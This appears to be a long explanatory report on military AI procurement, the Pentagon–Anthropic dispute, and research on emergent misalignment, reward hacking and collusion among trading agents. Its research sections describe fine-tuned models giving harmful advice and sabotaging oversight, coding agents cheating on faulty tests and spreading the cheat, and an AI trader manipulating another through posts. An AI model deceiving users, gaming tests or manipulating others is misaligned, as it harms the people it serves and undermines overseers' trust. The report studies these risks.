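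Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers to speed were long overdue for removal, but that the Pentagon hasn't built enough capacity to test what it now buys. Officials could test an older narrow system once because it stayed the same, but a general-purpose model changes with every release.

The Pentagon is also moving more slowly than it claims. It missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations from its lead projects.

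### The strategic case for speed

Critics sometimes understate the case for moving fast on military AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "Speed defines victory in the AI era." An army that finds targets and moves supplies faster than its enemy may win with fewer losses or deter an attack.

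Delay can also lead to deaths. If a new model analyzes drone footage more accurately than the old one, a year of paperwork prolongs avoidable mistakes, some of which may kill civilians. Commercial models improve so quickly that a slow approval process would always give soldiers outdated tools. And the Barrier Removal Board can't waive laws Congress has passed.

But the argument depends on the new system being better and on a rival being close behind. American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones that, according to Toh and Ayoub, made frequent errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. Testing for 90 days instead of 30 causes a two-month delay, which could matter a great deal if China is a month behind but very little if it is two years behind. Kane and Chaudhry add that the military that uses a technology most broadly gains the advantage, and it isn't necessarily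 the first to get it.

Some of the loudest calls to move faster come from people who sell the products. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, has said that the West has lost its ability to deter China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. He may be right, but his company would profit if both were reduced.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two limits. It barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising a later court opinion. But the January strategy required every new AI contract to permit "any lawful use".

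Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it had no intention of using AI in either way. It objected to a company deciding the matter. On this view, Congress and the courts set the limits on military force, and a software supplier should not add its own. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) quotes a post in which Hegseth said that America's soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

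On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, label the company a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force it to cooperate. The last two threats don't fit together well, since the label implies that Claude is too risky to use and invoking the Act implies that the government can't do without it.

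Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. Hegseth's order put far more than a $200 million contract at risk, because many of the largest American companies do some business with the Pentagon.

Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude on classified networks. According to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the company had to amend it. OpenAI says its contract forbids using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted terms close to those it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Outsiders can't check this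 because the government blacked out the whole oversight section in the copy The Intercept obtained.

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon months. American forces were using it in their campaign against Iran, and in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start the switch. On 1 May the Pentagon expanded the list of companies cleared to supply frontier models for its most secret networks from one to eight. By 10 September, Michael had said that about 90% of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report published in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was about a month after its own 180-day deadline.

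Michael said the change had "been great" and that some users preferred ChatGPT. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Sankar told CBS it hadn't disrupted operations. Both men had reason to say the switch went well, but nobody has reported a serious failure caused by it.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and that Hegseth's action was "arbitrary and capricious", as Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reports. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

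Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, so Anthropic was still shut out of the Pentagon.

### Can a supplier restrain a buyer?

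Anthropic was in an unusually strong position because its model was already running inside military systems and the Pentagon had no ready substitute on its most secret networks. Yet its refusal only led to a costly switch that lasted about seven months, and the Pentagon still got what it wanted from Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic could probably use that leverage only once. Michael now says that relying on one model is a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because the best model changes so often. With eight approved suppliers, a company that refuses mostly just loses sales. A limit would last only if every good supplier insisted on it, or if Congress made it law for all of them.

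A supplier also needs to know what its customer is doing. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an air strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. OpenAI may learn more, since its contract lets it place engineers with military commands. But engineers who help soldiers use the product every day may not be the best people to police how it is used.

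Still, Anthropic turned down the money and stuck to that decision despite the Pentagon's threats. In March Lin temporarily blocked the measures in her case, including Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from military contractors. A company with many civilian customers can do without the Pentagon's business, but Anduril would find that much harder. The huge private market therefore lets some AI companies refuse military work, even though it also pushes them towards profit.

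It isn't obvious that companies should have this power. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the Pentagon's contracts, told The Intercept that letting AI companies rule on life-and-death risks is a "subversion of democratic processes", and she wants independent assessment. The Pentagon supports some company safeguards. In June Michael said that AI companies had a responsibility to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was worried about products such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at hacking.

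### Civilian uses and general-purpose models

Much of what AI companies build has nothing to do with war, and some of it clearly benefits people. Google, a Pentagon supplier, also owns AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and biologists can look them up for free. Advertising, which Goertzel uses as his example of a bad incentive, brings in most of Google's revenue and so helped pay for one of the most useful tools in biology.

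Narrow AI sold for profit can also do good. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, with final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, compared ordinary breast screening with screening that used commercial AI software. With the software, radiologists found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% rarer in the AI group, though this could be due to chance. The company that sells the software makes money when hospitals find tumours, so its interests largely match the patients'.

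These examples rule out the strong version of the first claim, in which money pushes nearly all AI towards harm. A weaker version could still be true, because profit could produce cancer screening in one market and manipulative advertising in another.

The military now buys general-purpose models for its staff too, though it has asked for far more money for autonomous systems. The Department of War says more than 1.6 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, within six months. They entered "tens of millions" of prompts, an average of at most about 60 each, or two or three a week. For most of them, "AI-first" currently means an office assistant that isn't very good. One official told Vincent he could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what took four hours on government systems.

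When armies use general-purpose models, their narrowness may come more from how they are used than from how they are designed. The same model can summarise a supply report and rank targets. This makes it harder to judge a system by what it can do, so contracts and orders matter more.

All four companies' 2025 contracts provide for the "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, and allow the Pentagon to share its own test data. The Intercept received two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to reduce how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon say these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such term. But if the Pentagon does want fewer refusals, it has an obvious reason to ask for a model trained differently.

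## Training experiments: does specialising pay, and does it spread harm?

A bank or an army has reason to buy a specialised model only if it does the job better or more cheaply than a general one, and often it doesn't. But a customer can also train a general model further towards a narrow goal. Experiments with this kind of training are more worrying, because bad training on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. Many models show little or no effect, though, and developers can often prevent it.

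### Do specialised models work better?

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg built an LLM for finance called BloombergGPT. *FinGPT* (2023) reports that the model has about 50 billion parameters and estimates that training it on 708 billion tokens (words or parts of words) cost $2.67 million. BloombergGPT easily beat existing models on financial tasks, according to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), which treated the new general models' performance on such tasks as an open question.

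General models did better in more recent comparisons. *BizFinBench.v2* (2026) tested models on financial questions from real users. The best finance-specific model got 35.7% right. Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, got about 41%, and the best general model that anyone can download got 53.3%. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find mistakes in financial documents. Two finance-tuned models did substantially worse than Qwen3-8B, a small general model that scored only 40%.

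The second paper's explanation is that the underlying model largely limits what fine-tuning can achieve. Spotting an error in a set of accounts can take several steps of calculation, and a model that reasons poorly won't learn to do it from thousands of short answers about finance. Specialised models also become outdated quickly, because by the time a bank has tuned last year's model, a developer of general-purpose models may have released a better one.

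Narrow systems still have advantages for some uses. A carefully tuned model can beat a much larger one on a single task, as *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) notes, and small models can cost 10 to 100 times less to run. A card network also needs speed, because it has to approve a payment while the customer waits. A drone that has to recognise a vehicle from its camera may have room for only a small chip, and comparisons of text models don't cover jobs like that.

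The military has a better case than the banks for specialised language models. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model from OpenAI on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5, then one of the best models available, on infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, at three levels of reasoning effort. Their model scored higher in three of the 12 comparisons, lower in two and tied in seven.

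Some of those ties are weak evidence. At the medium setting, the military model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on cyber operations, which counted as a tie because there were only 142 questions. The company that makes the model also wrote the tests and keeps them secret. But unlike GPT-5, its model can run on a laptop. This is useful because an enemy may destroy a data centre or cut the network, and soldiers can't send classified material over public connections.

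A capable general model is the best starting point for most office work. If over-specialised AI arrives, it is more likely to be a broadly skilled model with a narrow objective than a system that knows only about shares or tanks.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that a hacker could exploit. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the team named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers, including instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash and calls for the eradication of humanity. A version fine-tuned on secure code didn't give such answers.

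Most of the model's answers were still normal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team picked because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a stronger effect later in 2025 by training models on bad medical advice, encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, and risky financial advice. Some of their models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost perfectly coherent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes financial data of this kind, in which the answers tell people to put their emergency savings into volatile assets, borrow to speculate or concentrate their money in a few high-risk investments. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended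 Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers given by Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, from zero to 40.7%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. From its original training text, a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them nasty. A nasty character would give bad advice, so fine-tuning a model on bad advice strengthens that character, which also misbehaves in other ways. The OpenAI researchers found an internal pattern they call the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it improved misaligned versions.

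They also generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including personal finance, with right and wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers caused misalignment in every field, while fine-tuning on right answers didn't. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. One model, fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance, told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

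Wang and colleagues got the same effect from reinforcement learning by rewarding a model for inaccurate answers, without showing it any bad examples. No sensible bank would deliberately train its assistant on wrong answers, but a broker could do something similar by accident if it rewarded a model for commissions, since poor advice sometimes earns more. In a more realistic test, the researchers studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. They found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

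### How general is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and collected more than a million answers. They trained each model twice, with different random choices, and counted the effect as consistent only if it appeared both times. Two of the 12 models met this standard, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They concluded that larger models are more vulnerable.

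Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how much its misbehaviour rose. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, including incorrect financial advice, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data. The rise in misbehaviour, as a share of the maximum possible rise, ranged from 0.565 for the worst-affected model to 0.001 for the least affected. Models fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions hardly changed.

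The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers suspect that their fine-tuning method reached too little of one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, to have much effect. The results also depend on the test. On Betley's original eight questions, incorrect financial advice looked worse than data that taught models to flatter users or make things up. On the broader test, that data did more than twice as much damage as the financial advice.

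Ordinary financial training seems much less harmful. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three very small models on normal questions and answers about finance, law and healthcare. On a test of common misconceptions, one model lost about six percentage points after training on healthcare or finance, while another gained about two on law and finance. The models that had started with safety training complied slightly more often with harmful requests, by 3.3 points on average. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) also finds that harmless specialist data can weaken a model's safeguards, which is a reason to test a model again after fine-tuning it.

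### Training models to win customers

The dystopian scenario is about systems that succeed at their task, so bad advice is an imperfect test of it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested it more closely by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win sales, votes and attention.

In the sales task, each model wrote competing pitches for 1,024 real electronics products. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. GPT-4o then checked pitches for 1,024 new products against the real product descriptions and flagged misleading claims. The tasks for campaign messages and social media posts used much the same method.

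The instructions told the models to stay truthful, but most kinds of bad behaviour became more common. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though nothing in the product description said so. These are the results for the second version of the training:

| Behaviour flagged | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
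| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The paper's summary makes the effect sound bigger. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of Llama's pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. Three GPT-4o checks of the untrained model gave results from 1.76% to 2.54%, so this rise could be noise. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, which is much harder to dismiss, but Llama's posts became more accurate.

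El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic facts. Misleading pitches and populist messages again became more common. On average, campaign disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Populism is also a debatable measure of harm, since human politicians win elections with it.

People preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so in that respect the simulated customers were reasonable stand-ins for real ones. But unlike real customers, who can return the watch case and leave an angry review, the simulated ones never learned which claims were false. Training on complaints and refunds as well as sales might have produced a more honest model.

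This is some of the best evidence for the second claim, that AI becomes narrow in aim, because the models neglected accuracy when they were rewarded only for popularity. It doesn't show the broad change of character that Betley found, since El and Zou looked for dishonesty only in the tasks they had trained the models to do.

### Telling a model to maximise profit

A company may be able to make a model put profit first with an instruction alone, without training it. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) asked eight models to review documents for a fictional manufacturer. In one document, workplace safety incidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the official reporting threshold. When instructed to maximise profitability, the models dismissed concerns like this 6.8 percentage points more often. They recommended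 telling the board in 60.5% of cases, compared with 74.4% without the instruction.

Three of the eight models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, barely changed. When the danger was obvious, as with an immediate breach of fire safety, every model warned about it, whatever its instructions.

In a follow-up with four models, instructions to maximise efficiency or growth, or just to use sound business judgment, had about as much effect as an instruction to maximise profit, while an instruction to prioritise safety had almost none. Perhaps any business goal, not just profit, makes some models more lenient in borderline cases.

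### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents that read one another's work, so one agent can copy another's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests. One test was faulty, and they could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

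Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did.

Warnings reduced cheating more than catching cheats did. An AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, but 34% of the agents that saw its decisions still cheated, perhaps because the rejected code showed them how. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two.

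The cheating didn't last long. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour until 30% of agents cheated, yet on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

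Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

Vaid didn't train any of these models, and the experiments involved writing code rather than trading or choosing targets. They bear on the third claim, about large-scale harm, because they show how one tolerated violation can lead to many more. People also copy each other's misconduct, but a company can't hire 256 people overnight and show them all the same bad example.

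### Preventing and reversing the damage

Stopping training early can often prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and found that it usually learned the task before it became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of the new skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), however, tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found none that made the model clearly better behaved once it had learned the narrow task equally well.

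Developers can also dilute bad training data with ordinary data. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became clearly misaligned. That model was trained on risky financial advice, and 18% of its answers were misaligned.

Repairing a misaligned model can take surprisingly little data. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on just 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, was less effective. In the Llama model with the risky financial training, it cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

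Some repairs are less reliable than they look. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which a treated model passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when given a particular kind of prompt. Paramkusham mixed safety examples into the training of small models and found that models with earlier safety training became, on average, 9.6 percentage points more likely to help with harmful requests.

Good behaviour can also spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The model did better than an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit. When the conversations were only about health, it still improved on 17 of 19 tests in other areas, including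 cheating on coding tasks. Its behaviour also worsened less when the researchers later trained it to give bad medical advice. The study supports Goertzel's idea that AI should learn from the start by doing things that help people, though OpenAI ran it on its own models and partly with its own private tests.

A company has good reason to use these methods against emergent misalignment, because an assistant that recommends bank robbery would hurt its business. It has much less reason to fix a model whose slightly misleading pitches sell more watch cases, so that failure may last longer.

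### Models trained for war

No published experiment appears to have rewarded a model for military success and then checked whether it became more willing to deceive or harm people in other settings, which would be the best test of the military version of the scenario. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a hypothetical defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less and ends up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems.

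FitzGerald and colleagues checked whether military training had damaged their model's general abilities. On six public tests, covering subjects such as science, arithmetic and common misconceptions, they found a significant loss in only one of 18 comparisons. Such tests are good at detecting a drop in ability, but they would probably not show whether the model had become more ruthless.

General models already know a good deal about the rules of war. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested them on questions such as when soldiers may open fire and how they should treat detainees. The models answered between 81% and 95% of the questions correctly, and none refused more than 1.7%. But a model that knows these rules might not recommend following them when its score depends on winning.

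The closest public study of military models, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), tested how often 31 public models and three military ones refused questions from veterans of the US Army and special forces. Some models refused almost everything, with rates as high as 98.2%. The researchers also modified a military-tuned model so that it answered far more questions, with little loss of skill on other military tasks. They argue that closed military models should eventually refuse nothing.

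They have a point, because a medic under fire needs an immediate answer about a gunshot wound, even though the question involves violence. But soldiers have a legal duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and a model that never refuses would leave that judgment entirely to the person using it.

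## Simulated markets run by AI traders and investors

A trading agent makes money from other traders, some of which will also be AI agents, so testing one model alone can miss what happens when many trade with each other. Economists have built simulated markets in which AI agents do this thousands of times. The researchers set the true value of every asset, so they can tell when a price is wrong. In some of these markets, agents that seek only their own profit collude, inflate bubbles or start runs on healthy funds, while in others they make prices more accurate.

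### How Q-learning works

Many of these studies use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every action it can take. Each cell contains a Q-value, the agent's running estimate of the immediate and future profit from taking that action in that situation.

At each step the agent looks up its situation and usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. Now and then it takes a random action instead, in case it has missed something better. It then sees how much money it made and updates the cell for the action it took:

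new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α, the forgetting rate, is the weight on the latest result, and ρ is the weight on future profit. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the agent earns 4, the best Q-value in the next situation is 10 and ρ is 0.9. The latest result is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10, or 13. With α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 10.3, and with α at 0.5 it rises to 11.5. A high forgetting rate makes the agent learn quickly, but a few lucky or unlucky trades can mislead it.

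The agent repeats this many thousands of times, taking fewer random actions as it goes. It never learns why an action is profitable, and its table contains nothing about other people's losses, so both its skill and its objective are narrow.

### Collusion without an agreement

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which Q-learning agents trade an asset that lasts only one period, like an option about to expire. The agents are speculators who know exactly what the asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. A third group, which could include pension funds hedging a risk, buys more when the price falls but doesn't try to work out the asset's value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, which it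 can't tell apart.

A speculator's profit is the gap between the asset's value and its price, multiplied by the size of the trade. But large orders move the price and shrink the gap. Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth $12 more than everyone else expects, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys four units, the price rises by $8 and each makes $16. If they each buy only three, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18. But a speculator who buys 4.5 units while the other sticks to three makes $20.25, so each has a reason to cheat.

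Dou and colleagues score collusion from 0, for ordinary competition, to 1, for a perfect cartel. If each speculator in the example made $17, halfway between $16 and $18, the score would be 0.5.

Their agents couldn't communicate and remembered only the previous period's price and value, but in a wide range of markets they still made higher profits than they would have by competing. Liquidity, the market's ability to absorb orders, fell. Prices reflected the speculators' knowledge less well and were further from true values. In the example, holding back leaves the price $6 too low, compared with $4 when the speculators compete. Dou and colleagues describe the study as a qualitative proof of concept, so the direction of these effects matters more than their size.

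The agents reached this outcome in two ways. When there was little noise trading and prices were fairly inefficient, they learned to punish each other. If the last price had moved further than mutual restraint would explain, one of them had probably traded too aggressively. All the agents then traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profits. In the example, cheating gains $2.25 once and each round of punishment costs $2, so two rounds would deter a patient speculator.

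Collusion through punishment works only if agents can tell cheating from chance, which is hard when noise traders place large random orders. It also fails when prices are very efficient, because informed speculators then have to trade so cautiously to protect what they know that they can infer little from the price about what their rivals did. Dou and colleagues prove that rational speculators couldn't sustain this kind of collusion in either market.

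Yet the Q-learning agents made excess profits there too, because of a flaw in how they learn. Aggressive strategies involve bigger trades, so luck affects their results more. After a run of bad luck, an agent drops the strategy, rarely tries it again and never finds out that it was good. After a run of good luck, the agent keeps using the strategy until the luck averages out or turns bad. Over time this weeds out the aggressive strategies, so all the agents end up trading too gently and earn more as a result. The paper calls this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

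| | Punishing rivals | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise and inefficient prices | Much noise or efficient prices |
| Who mainly loses | Investors who ignore the asset's value | Noise traders |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of valuing the future more | More collusion | Little change |

An agent could gain by upgrading alone to a better algorithm that exploits this second kind of collusion. But when Dou and colleagues let the agents choose how advanced their own learning would be, the agents settled on cruder versions. If one agent upgrades, the others have to follow, and the extra profit disappears for everyone.

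Human traders collude too, but experiments suggest that people usually need to talk to each other first. Competition law generally focuses on that kind of communication or agreement. AI agents might therefore collude where people would have competed, without leaving messages that a regulator could use as evidence.

### Are the agents really punishing each other?

Earlier studies of Q-learning agents that set product prices made the punishment explanation popular. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) disputes it in that setting. When agents from separate training runs met for the first time, with learning switched off, coordination fell by 80%. The agents also "retaliated" against any unexpected price, including a rise that would have helped them both. They undercut even an opponent that did punish them, although the punishment was permanent. They seem to have learned a habit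 that suited their training partner, rather than learning to threaten punishment.

Genuine punishment does appear with a newer kind of learning algorithm. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that two such algorithms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

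It makes little difference to customers whether high prices come from threats or from bad learning. The cause matters more to regulators, because better learning could remove an accidental habit but might make deliberate punishment more effective.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most of this research uses only two firms, while both theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as more firms join. The theory in Dou and colleagues' paper predicts the same for speculators. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* also says there is now substantial evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice, so the problem isn't confined to simulations, at least for ordinary products.

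### Agents that plan bubbles

In later work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the speculators a planning module so they could account for how today's trades would change tomorrow's market. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026) describes the new market as including trend followers, who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen, and traders who want to correct wrong prices but can't afford to do it fully.

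The speculators learned to buy aggressively together, let the trend followers push the price up further, and then sell together. For instance, they might push a $100 share to $110, wait while trend followers take it to $130, and sell before it collapses. They could also do the reverse, driving a price too low and then buying.

This is harder to coordinate than quiet restraint. Once a bubble is large, each speculator gains by selling before the others, but the others have little means of punishing a cheat if the bubble never gets large. The agents still managed it with a more elaborate version of the price triggers, without communicating or sharing any intention. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that made the market much more fragile.

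This result is more worrying than artificial stupidity because the harm comes from agents being better at their job. An owner who wants higher returns has a strong incentive to add planning, and the losses fall on third parties.

Some agents also learn to deceive. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM traders, describes a reinforcement-learning trader that controlled an LLM posting on a simulated social network. The trader learned to manipulate another trader that followed the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

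### Who starts a run on a fund?

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares narrow and general systems by giving Q-learning agents and LLMs the same decision. Each agent has a share in an investment fund and can either redeem it (take the money out now) or stay until the fund's investments pay off.

Redeeming pays R1. Staying pays:

(N − W(1 + λ))/(N − W) × R1 × Rθ

N is the number of investors and W the number who leave. R is the most the fund's investments can return, and θ measures how well the economy is doing, between 0 and 1. The fund has to sell assets in a hurry to pay investors who leave, and λ measures how much it loses by doing so.

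Consider a fund with ten investors that must sell assets worth 1.5 to pay out 1 in cash. An investor who leaves always gets 1. An investor who stays gets 1.2 if nobody leaves, 1.05 if two people leave and 0.94 if three do. Anyone who expects three others to leave therefore does better by leaving too, even though nothing is wrong with the fund. Fear of withdrawals can thus cause withdrawals, as in a bank run.

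The experiment had 50 investors, 30 of whom could choose, and λ was 0.25. The Q-learning agents trained for 500,000 rounds. For the LLM investors, the researchers used DeepSeek's R1 model, which writes out its reasoning, and asked it separately for each investor's decision. In theory, everyone should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.77. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

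Both kinds of agent got the easy cases right. In the intermediate cases, the Q-learning agents all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above, as if each expected the others to be equally likely to stay or leave. The LLMs split, although they were copies of one model with identical instructions. Their written reasoning shows that some stayed because they expected everyone to choose the best outcome for the group, while others left because they expected a rush to leave or were preparing for the worst.

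Anand and colleagues then added default risk. Instead of a steady return of Rθ, the fund now paid R with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return was the same, so an investor who cares only about averages should make the same choice as before. The LLMs worked out the expected values and hardly changed their behaviour. The Q-learning agents kept pulling out until θ reached roughly 0.85. With θ at 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody leaves and 1.05 even if all 29 others do, so the agents earned less on average by leaving.

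The reason is the "hot stove effect", named after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then won't sit on a cold one either. Suppose an agent correctly values staying at 1.6 and uses the experiment's forgetting rate of 0.1. Each default pays nothing and cuts the estimate by a tenth, so five in a row lower it to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from leaving. When θ is 0.8, the chance of five defaults in a row is one in 3,125, but over a long enough training run they are almost certain to happen. The agent then starts leaving, and because it takes fewer and fewer random actions, it may never correct its estimate.

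This flaw is much the same as artificial stupidity, which made the agents in Dou and colleagues' market richer at other people's expense. Here it makes the agents themselves poorer and could bring down a sound fund. Lowering the forgetting rate only delayed the problem. Reducing the losses from a default helped more. When investors got back 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the same average return, the Q-learning agents no longer left in cases where staying was clearly better.

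The LLMs became more predictable when each investor received a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of the true figure. Each LLM then reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold, and the LLMs' decisions closely matched the theory. The Q-learning agents redeemed too much when these estimates were imprecise. Anand and colleagues point out that, without private estimates, the LLMs lacked the shared expectations and conventions that help people coordinate.

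The comparison favours general systems, but it isn't quite fair, because the LLMs could read the payoff formula in their instructions while the Q-learning agents had to discover the payoffs by trial and error. The researchers also told the LLMs to maximise their own return, the same narrow objective the Q-learning agents had. The experiment therefore shows that broader skill can prevent some costly mistakes, but it doesn't test whether an investor with broader values would behave better.

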